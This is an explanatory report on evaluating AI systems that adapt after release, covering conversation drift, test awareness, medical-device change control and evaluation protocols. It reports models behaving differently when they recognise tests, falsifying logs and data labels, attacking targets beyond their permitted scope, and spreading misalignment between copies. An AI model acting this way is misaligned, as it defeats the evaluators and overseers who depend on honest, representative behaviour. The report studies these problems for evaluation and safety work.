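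The content responsible for such changes is hard to find and remove. In a test on ten political topics, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each topic. After reading conservative texts with these gaps, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases. The general slant of a long text seems to matter more than its statements on a particular question.

### The effect of length alone

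In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens after harmful tasks for AI agents, to test the effect of length separately from that of meaning. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 40% according to the paper's text, or to 10% according to its abstract. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean that it did more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals don't clearly reflect better judgment either, since its performance on harmless tasks fell by half and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered the refusals. Random tokens are also unlike anything in a normal chat.

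### Drift that levels off or reverses

Other researchers study *persona drift*, a model's gradual move away from the character and tone its developer intended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. In tests of three newer open-weight models, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found consistent drift in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

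Drift doesn't always keep growing. In text-rewriting tasks and simulated conversations with users, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift settled at a stable level, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions across models from ten organizations, but one added message largely restored the intended tone. Compaction, in which software shortens the older parts of a conversation to save space, did not reliably restore it, so evaluators can't assume that compaction removes the drift.

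These experiments measured models' tone and how well they stuck to a task. A reminder that restores a model's usual tone may not restore its usual refusals, so it still needs a separate safety test.

### What single-turn tests still measure

Single-turn tests, which open a new session for every prompt, are accurate for products that do the same, such as a program that classifies support tickets one at a time or a tool that translates each document separately. They are also accurate for the first message of any chat without stored memories.

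Single-turn results may be close to a chatbot's average, since most exchanges are short, but an average can hide the users at greatest risk. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails to discourage self-harm at the two rates above, 30.0% in shorter conversations and 41.1% in longer ones, and 5% of the relevant messages come from the longer conversations. The overall failure rate would be 30.6%, barely above the rate for the shorter ones. Reporting results separately by conversation length would reveal the difference.

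Long conversations change the models in different directions, so no fixed correction can turn a single-turn score into a long-conversation score. Single-turn tests can also mislead someone choosing between models. With no history, GPT-4o had a risk score of 0.77 and Grok 4.1 Fast had 1.65. After 116 turns, GPT-4o scored 2.12, higher than Grok's average of 1.91 across the whole experiment.

Users can also deliberately steer a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model that answers safely at first may not do so later.

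Features such as OpenAI's safety summaries make a model's response to even the first message of a new chat depend on earlier conversations. Testing ChatGPT with a blank history would leave out a safeguard that some at-risk users will have. To include it, an evaluator has to create the earlier conversations and account for the summaries expiring.

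## Models that infer from the prompts that they are being tested

A single prompt that looks like a test can change a model's behavior, whereas a chatbot may take hundreds of messages to drift. Test prompts often feature invented companies, neatly posed dilemmas and unusually easy chances to misbehave. A model can respond to these patterns without any update to its weights. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for any sign that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, without implying anything about consciousness.

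If every prompt opens a new session, a model that can infer it is being tested is still a frozen system. Its adaptation gap is zero, and any error in the evaluation counts as input shift. This case belongs with the others because an unlabeled input still gives the model information that the evaluator did not mean to supply. Resetting the model, the remedy that works best in the other cases, does not help here because the next test prompt will look just as much like a test.

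### Recognition and its effect on behavior

Recognizing a test does not by itself distort the result. Let t be the share of test prompts that the model treats as tests, and d the share of real prompts that it mistakes for tests. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it thinks it is being tested and f₀ its failure rate otherwise. If the two sets of prompts are equally difficult in other respects, then

deployment failure rate − measured failure rate = (t − d)(f₀ − f₁).

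Suppose a model infers that it is being tested on 40% of test prompts and 1% of real ones. It fails on 2% of the prompts where it makes this inference and 6% of the others. Evaluators would measure a failure rate of 4.4%, but the rate in deployment would be about 6%. If the inference didn't affect the model's behavior, the two rates would be equal even if it recognized every test.

An evaluation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognize tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the second case, f₁ is higher than f₀.

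There is good evidence that models can tell test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate the two. In all six models tested, a probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe can pick up a difference in style that the model never uses when it chooses an answer. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't predict whether it will act on that knowledge, or how well it can control this.

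A model can also learn during training what tests look like, for instance when developers use old evaluations as training material. This learning changes the weights before release, whereas the model recognizes a test later, when it responds to a particular prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them safer, even when they write nothing about being tested.

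### What changed while OpenAI trained o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked this learning in the reasoning model o3 by examining its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. During a training stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That training included no alignment tests, so a model can get better at spotting them without practicing on them.

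The researchers also tracked *metagaming*, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight not mentioned in the scenario. It appeared alongside both good and bad behavior. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, metagaming rose during training while the rate of misbehavior ended about where it started.

Results on two other tests changed between the end of that stage and the released model. In one, the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the other, the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In both tests, more reasoning about grading went with worse behavior, the opposite of what one would expect from a model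 that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the drop in the log test occurred because the model had acquired better reasons for its behavior or because it had stopped writing the old ones down.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often newer models write that they are being tested. Some of these rates come from a simulation of coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The others come from Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments.

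| Setting | Model | Runs with written evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Codex tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

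In the simulation, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, which is 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flagged tasks. The tasks in which a model wrote about being evaluated therefore don't explain Astra's lower count.

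Written recognition of tests can't have hidden much of Astra's own misbehavior either. Even if it had prevented every serious flag in the 9.6% of runs where it appeared, Astra's rate of serious flags in the remaining runs would be 0.069% instead of 0.063%. The hidden share could be much larger if Astra also recognized tests without mentioning it.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one of its environments, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the high rates of evaluation awareness and a testing period of only three days. Suppose Astra recognized half of these runs as tests and never falsified labels in them. Its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still about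 a hundredth of Sol's. Written awareness at the reported rates therefore could not explain the difference between the models. Apollo's doubt is most justified if Astra also recognized many of the tests without saying so in writing.

Signs of evaluation awareness increased again in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's November 17 system card, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course, and takes the similar scores as a sign of losing ground. But we would also expect similar scores if recognition had little effect on behavior. Comparing the two releases can't show which explanation is right, because the models differ in many other ways.

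### When the model thinks nothing is real

One test of Astra may have overstated its danger. Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

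In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes identified real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly inferred that the targets were fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on the real internet. The institute doesn't yet know how much this reasoning affected Astra's actions and is running further experiments.

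A model can be dangerous if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI's card mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. Such a model will fail less often on real tasks only if it recognizes that they are real.

A model can also recognize a test without knowing what it tests for. One of OpenAI's evaluations gives an agent an authorized hacking target and a second, forbidden one. An agent that expects a grader to check its answer has recognized an evaluation, but it may not suspect that the second target is a trap. GPT-6 Astra's metagaming in this test was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the trap. A single figure for evaluation awareness combines recognizing the test with suspecting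 the trap, although only the suspicion gives the model a direct reason to avoid the forbidden target.

### Changing what the model believes

A model may write that it is being tested mainly in the most artificial scenarios, where it would have behaved differently anyway. Comparing runs with and without such statements can therefore mislead, so several groups have changed the model's apparent belief about whether it is being tested and measured its behavior.

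One method is to edit the chain of thought. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated, and its covert behavior increased. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that inserting or removing statements about being evaluated had at most small effects on these models' answers.

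Another method is *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic used this to suppress features associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Written signs of this awareness dropped significantly, and in some cases misaligned behavior increased, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement over them. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem also steered models' test awareness and found that the size and direction of the effect on safety-relevant behavior differed between models.

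These results support the view that evaluations overstate the safety of some models. The Anthropic experiment is especially relevant because it tested a commercial model before release and found the effect the critics feared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

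The results from Knecht and colleagues suggest instead that a statement such as "this may be a test" often has little influence on what the model does. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol is consistent with this. Neither result rules out an effect from recognition that the model doesn't write down, since deleting a sentence from the chain of thought leaves in place the prompt that led to it. Steering also affects this unwritten recognition, but it may change other things, such as the model's general caution. An increase in misbehavior after steering therefore doesn't cleanly measure what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

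The evidence doesn't support applying the same correction to all models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's score is inflated has to run this kind of experiment on that model, preferably using more than one method.

### Test prompts drawn from real use

A more direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI's Codex simulation starts from real tasks, keeping the earlier conversation and having the new model rewrite the final turn from scratch. Repeating the actions for real could cause damage, so a language model imitates the tools' responses and can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

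To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original run and the simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI considers this figure more informative than the gap in awareness between the simulation (9.6%) and the original tasks (0.76%), because the original runs came from several models. A better comparison would use Astra's own runs in real use. OpenAI found that metagaming was almost equally common in production and in the simulation, which also suggests that the simulation added few clues.

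Earlier checks of real traffic found very little metagaming. OpenAI's study of o3 and newer models reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. These figures exclude any cases the automated search missed, because people reviewed only the ones it flagged.

Tests built from real tasks are poorly suited to finding rare dangers. At Astra's rate in the simulation, a test of 1,000 tasks would produce less than one serious flag on average, and few employees ask a coding agent for help with a weapon. OpenAI's staff may also assign different tasks than the public would, and using customers' conversations instead raises privacy problems. Because the new model writes only the final turn, the simulation also misses any change in behavior that would have built up if that model had written the earlier turns too.

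Evaluators therefore still need invented scenarios for rare and severe cases, but they can make these more plausible. Anthropic tried this with Petri, a tool in which one language model acts out a situation to test another. Its researchers rewrote the instructions behind the less believable scenarios and added an automated classifier for realism. They ran Petri on ten models, using two models to act out the scenarios and three to judge the transcripts. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness. However, making a scenario more plausible may also make it more or less tempting, so a change in behavior after the rewrite may not be due to reduced awareness.

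Evaluators can also report results separately for runs in which the model wrote about being tested. OpenAI suggests treating tests with metagaming much like contaminated ones, whose questions the model saw during training. Separating the runs takes little work, but it misses those in which the model recognized the test without writing so, and the remaining runs may be on easier tasks overall. Developers could train models not to write such remarks, but models might then still recognize tests and leave no written evidence of it. OpenAI's researchers are instead using the remarks to validate other detection methods while models still write them.

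## Rules for medical devices and other products that keep learning

If a system changes after release, its earlier test results may no longer apply. Medical regulators have had to decide which changes those results still cover, because they approve software that reads scans, sounds alarms in intensive care or recommends ventilator settings, and its makers want to keep improving it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a maker who wants to change it generally has to apply again.

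### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A *locked* algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, while an *adaptive* algorithm keeps learning in use, so its result can change. *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* draws this distinction and notes that the devices the FDA had cleared by 2022 were typically locked.

The two terms nearly match the distinction between frozen and adapting systems. A classifier that recomputes its normalization statistics for each batch is not locked, even if its weights stay the same. A program that its maker retrains once a year is locked between updates, and evaluators can test each version in the ordinary way. The definition suits language models less well, because most of them choose words partly at random and would not count as locked even in a fresh session.

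Chinese and Japanese regulators also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. Locking removes the adaptation gap but doesn't prevent input shift. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a locked program may get worse at reading the images, and the maker may need a lengthy new application to correct the program.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

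In a *predetermined change control plan*, a maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the maker can introduce those changes later without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

The current version of the recommendations is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the three parts that the FDA's December 2024 version explains in detail:

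- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The recommendations are not binding, and makers can still apply separately for each change. The FDA suggests three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A maker can improve accuracy by retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population. The maker can also add compatible equipment or, within limits, new inputs, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use throughout.

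The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, four of which appear below.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms while detection stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion program for doctors | Running on other phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
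| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | Making the same change with a different standard for the correct answer |
| Ultrasound assistant | Retraining that improves detection of abnormalities | Advertising better results in a subgroup of children |

In the first example, retraining gives the monitor an unplanned ability. It might well help patients, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker can't advertise the ability under the existing approval. The ventilator example shows that authorization also depends on how the maker evaluates a change. The maker made the planned change but evaluated it against a different reference standard, and that alone took the change outside the plan.

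A plan can include updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The maker must state how often the device will change and whether every copy will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The FDA recognizes that automatic updates are more complex and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the device. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff urged manufacturers planning automatic or local updates to consult the agency before applying. A plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn by itself, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

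### Testing every version

Under the FDA's recommendations, the maker tests each change before releasing it. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. If a change misses its pass mark and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. Suppose a device originally detects 90% of cases, and an update is allowed to lose at most 2 percentage points. If each update loses 1.5 points, every version passes the comparison with the previous one, yet after five updates the device detects only 82.5%. The second update would fail the comparison with the original, because it detects 87%, a loss of 3 points.

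Frequent updates make testing harder in another way. If a test mistakenly passes 5% of harmful updates and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 harmful updates is 64%. A maker who repeatedly reuses the same test data will also tend to choose updates that suit those cases. Fresh test data would solve the reuse problem, but someone would have to label it with the correct answers.

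An image classifier that uses Tent or ETA could in principle go through such a test automatically. The operator would pause adaptation at intervals, run stored labeled images through the current network, and restore an earlier version if accuracy had fallen too far. This would probably have caught the collapse of ETA that Press and colleagues observed, since a collapsed network is unlikely to do well on the stored images either. The test would be less reliable for smaller changes. It could reject a helpful update, because a network that has adapted to fog may do worse on stored photographs taken in clear weather.

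Even an accurate test of a learning device may measure the wrong thing. For example, an update might help the device find more abnormalities in stored scans without changing any patient's treatment. Haimerl's *Validation of Continuously Learning AI/ML Systems in Medical Devices* examines automated validation and focuses on how technical measures relate to clinical effects. An earlier paper on learning devices, *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (2021) by Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, responded to the FDA's action plan of that year.

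The FDA also expects makers to watch for harm and loss of performance after each update and asks whether they will have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. Restoring an old version is easiest when the maker controls every update. If each hospital's copy has adapted separately, the maker needs a record of every copy's state.

### How many devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues found these plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, the available information covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers remain.

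The count does not show whether any of the 43 devices adapts continuously in use. One documented update under a plan involved a locked device, Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its maker retrained the program and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of patients with and without the disease that it classifies correctly) and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups. It was also locked and replaced the earlier version.

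Updates of any kind appear uncommon. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported being updated with new data. Some makers may have updated their devices without reporting it, but the FDA's experience so far is much more useful for understanding occasional retraining than continuous adaptation.

### The EU's AI Act

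The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical devices, the provider must complete a conformity assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

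Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. For example, if a triage program sends one group of patients for more scans than others, doctors will find more disease in that group partly because they scanned it more. A program that learns from those results may then rate the group as even higher risk.

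The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a future change for it to count as planned. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* considers the FDA's plans the most developed outside model for this. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in the EU's separate rules for medical devices for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning after release, and suggests that manufacturers may lock their algorithms as a result.

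The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice relies on updated risk reports. Signatories must revise their report on a model if they have reason to believe their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what it can do. They must also update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. A developer knows when it has added a tool, but it can find out whether users' inputs have changed the model only by monitoring it, so how well the duty to revise works depends on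 the quality of that monitoring.

### NIST's case for continuous updating

Safeguards may also have to change after release because attackers find ways around them. On June 9, 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. To make new attacks too expensive to find, NIST recommended that developers keep searching for them, update their guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds.

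Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. The argument in Vassilev's 2025 manuscript has four steps:

1. Take a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, and a program that checks proofs.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
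3. Write a program that searches through blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x. The program's length is about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement would be false. A checker that accepts only valid proofs can therefore never confirm the statement for any x.

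This shows that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof the checker can accept. But those statements concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. It does not follow that some harmful prompt will always get through, because a filter that rejects everything is consistent with the theorem. Such a filter is useless, so a proof about practical guardrails would have to take into account the harmless prompts they need to accept.

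Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists in principle. In practice, there are so many possible prompts that nobody could write the list, and incompleteness adds little to that obstacle.

NIST's advice is still sensible, because the best evidence for it comes from experience with attacks. Vassilev cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The theorem doesn't estimate how many successful attacks remain after an update or how hard they are to find, and it doesn't cover systems that become less safe through ordinary use.

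Continuously updating guardrails creates more work for evaluators, because each update changes the system they tested. An update that blocks a new attack may also block harmless requests or let an old attack through again. If the guardrail updates itself from incoming prompts, it becomes an adapting system, like the filter whose threshold changed with each batch.

### What would carry over to general-purpose AI

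Several parts of the medical procedure also apply to other products. The developer of an assistant with a memory, for example, can decide before release which parts of its state may change, set pass marks, and compare the current state with both the previous one and the release state. The developer can also keep a copy of every tested state in order to restore a safe one. This procedure would have caught the decline in Shao and colleagues' coding agent if the developer had tested new strategies before using them and kept the test requests out of the agent's memory.

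The rule that a device must keep its intended use is much harder to transfer to general assistants. For a program that checks the position of feeding tubes, the rule excludes nearly everything else it might learn to do. A general assistant's intended use includes chemistry, programming and persuasion, so the assistant could become much more capable of helping with a weapon or a cyberattack without leaving its intended use. A developer would need separate limits for dangerous capabilities.

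Medical tests also depend on a correct answer that specialists can establish, even if it takes time, such as whether a feeding tube is in the right place. But competent judges can disagree about whether an assistant should answer a question about explosives, which depends on who is asking and why. Automated judges also make mistakes, as Antonelli and colleagues found with broken outputs.

Monitoring after release would also find less for chatbots than for medical devices. A hospital often learns that a patient has been harmed and can report it to the maker, but someone who gets working malware from a chatbot has no reason to report it. Some users also work hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards, while patients rarely try to deceive a diagnostic program.

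The pace of change is another obstacle. A maker that retrains a program once a year can fully validate each version, but an agent may write to its memory after every task. Developers would instead have to test at intervals, or re-evaluate the agent whenever its drift exceeds a set limit.

These difficulties depend more on the product than on the model inside it. For example, a hospital might use a general-purpose language model only to sort referral letters among ten departments. The hospital could compare the model's choices with the departments that eventually treated the patients, and retest each update much as the FDA recommends.

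## Evaluation protocols for systems that adapt

Ideally, evaluators would test an adapting system after every change, much as the maker of a medical device tests each version under a predetermined change control plan. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt separately to each user. They propose *trajectory-centered evaluation*, in which evaluators let a system adapt to many simulated streams of inputs and measure how its behavior changes over each one.

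These measurements have two uses. *Landscape characterization* estimates which kinds of behavior the system can develop and how likely each is. *Trajectory forecasting* predicts how a particular deployed copy will change from its current state. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect landscape characterization to matter most for decline through ordinary use, and forecasting to matter most for catching a user steering a copy toward harm.

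### Record what can change and when it resets

The evaluator first lists every part of the system's state, along with what changes it, which users share it and what resets it. For a company assistant, the list might show that context clears with each new session, that notes last until the user deletes them, and that the document index takes in uploads from all employees and never resets. Design documents may not be enough for this, since agents can save what they learn in unexpected places, as Liu and colleagues' OpenClaw agents did.

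The list determines how long the test streams must be. If the system resets at fixed intervals, as some image classifiers do, one full interval is enough. If nothing resets it, the evaluator must choose a length, and the result applies only to copies that have adapted for at most that long. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends reporting such a limit as the evaluation's validity horizon.

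Barez also proposes requiring developers to log what a model learns after release, mainly so that investigators can work out how its behavior changed. The logs would also help evaluators check their own test streams by comparing what deployed copies learned with what the test copies learned.

The list should include any route by which one copy can influence another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with mostly benign motivations at release could develop dangerous ones on rare inputs and pass them to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X, as an example of an odd trait spreading this way. Of the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed such spread. Redwood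 Research considered the most serious version, in which copies consistently work against their developer, still quite unlikely because the models of the time were poor at long-term planning and avoiding notice, but it expects both abilities to improve.

### Test a frozen copy as a baseline

Without a frozen copy for comparison, an evaluator can mistake a change in the inputs for a change in the system. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, demonstrated this with an email assistant and one mailbox from the energy company Enron. The mailbox held 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was approaching collapse. The running total of violations, such as leaks of private information, rose for an assistant with memory, but it also rose for one without memory because messages were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. A running total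 can never fall, so a rise is weak evidence that the system has changed.

In their main experiments, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave the model each test request twice, once with memory and once without. They attributed a violation to memory if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from the retrieved items. In a typical case, a medical office assistant answers a question about one diabetic patient's medication with details from another patient's record.

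This count leaves out the cases where memory makes an unsafe answer safe. If memory makes 8 of 40 answers unsafe and 5 others safe, the count gives 20%, but the failure rate rises by only 7.5 percentage points. Both numbers are useful, because the 20% is the share of people whom memory would harm, and the 7.5 points show whether the product as a whole has become less safe. An evaluator with paired answers can report both without collecting more data.

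### Run ordinary, unusual and hostile streams

Pacchiardi and colleagues call the test environment a *trajectory elicitation sandbox*. It runs many long streams of inputs in parallel. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which allows exact comparisons between systems. Simulated users can react to the system's answers, which reproduces feedback loops, such as a customer who gets an unreasonable refund and comes back for another. An agent can also generate part of its own stream by choosing web pages or tasks. In that case, the sandbox's design must account for the possibility that the agent recognizes the test and behaves differently.

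Ordinary streams should resemble expected use, including its small share of harmful requests. An evaluator might also include harmless but unusual streams, such as those from a novelist who writes about murder every day, a moderator who pastes in hateful posts for the assistant to classify, and a user who talks to the assistant for ten hours at a time. These users aren't attacking the system, but their copies of the system may end up far from the average. Hostile streams come from testers who deliberately try to change the system's state.

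Chen and colleagues also recommend evaluating attacks and ordinary experience in separate tracks. In the ordinary track, the agent encounters successes, failures, refusals and corrections while the safety tests stay fixed, so the results can show whether safety declines, improves or stays the same. Combining the tracks into one failure rate would require an estimate of how common attackers are, which evaluators rarely have.

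Hostile streams may not need to be long. Chen and colleagues report results from SkillMisevo-Bench, in which agents learn skills from a series of tasks and then face harmful requests in a fresh session. Across two agent setups, the combined attack success rate was 16.0% when the series contained no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the rise came from the first three. The hostile track needs its own baseline because some attacks succeed even without malicious tasks in the series.

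### Vary the order and the mix

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that the development of *self-evolving* agents, which rewrite their own memories, skills or procedures, is path-dependent. An evaluator who presents the test inputs in only one order may therefore get results that are specific to that order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving assistants the same interactions in the original order, in shuffled blocks of 50, and fully shuffled. Violations due to memory generally still increased as the memory filled, so the content mattered more than the order. One of the eight memory designs, MemTree, stores information in a tree whose shape depends on what arrives first, and its violation rate fell substantially under the full shuffle. Testing MemTree only on shuffled interactions would have underestimated its risk in the original order.

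Shuffling can also make a stream unrealistic, for example by putting a correction before the mistake it corrects. Every evaluation should therefore include the natural order and use shuffled versions to check how much the order matters.

The mix of inputs should vary too. An evaluator can hold the number of tasks constant and change the share of harmful requests, the range of subjects or the number of people whose records the assistant handles. This separates the effect of a stream's length from the effect of its contents. It also shows which kinds of customer need a separate evaluation.

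### Suspend learning and test a copy

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending the system's learning at regular intervals along each stream to measure its capabilities and propensities. Suspending learning matters because the system could otherwise learn from the tests themselves. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warned in February 2026 that models given the same evaluations repeatedly might adapt to them, making the evaluation part of the learning signal. Barez raises the same concern about a model that learns to pass evaluations without becoming safe. Khattar and colleagues found that most of their small models became less compliant after training on harmful prompts, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

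Testing a disposable copy prevents the tests from changing the system under study:

1. Pause the stream and save the complete state.
2. Load the saved state into a separate copy that cannot write to the original's memory, files or weights.
3. Run a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks, restoring the saved state before each one.
4. Delete the copy, along with any files and logs the original could later read.
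5. Resume the stream from the saved state.

Restoring the system's state before each test keeps one test from influencing the next. This works better than switching off all adaptation, because a test conversation with several messages still needs its context to build up normally.

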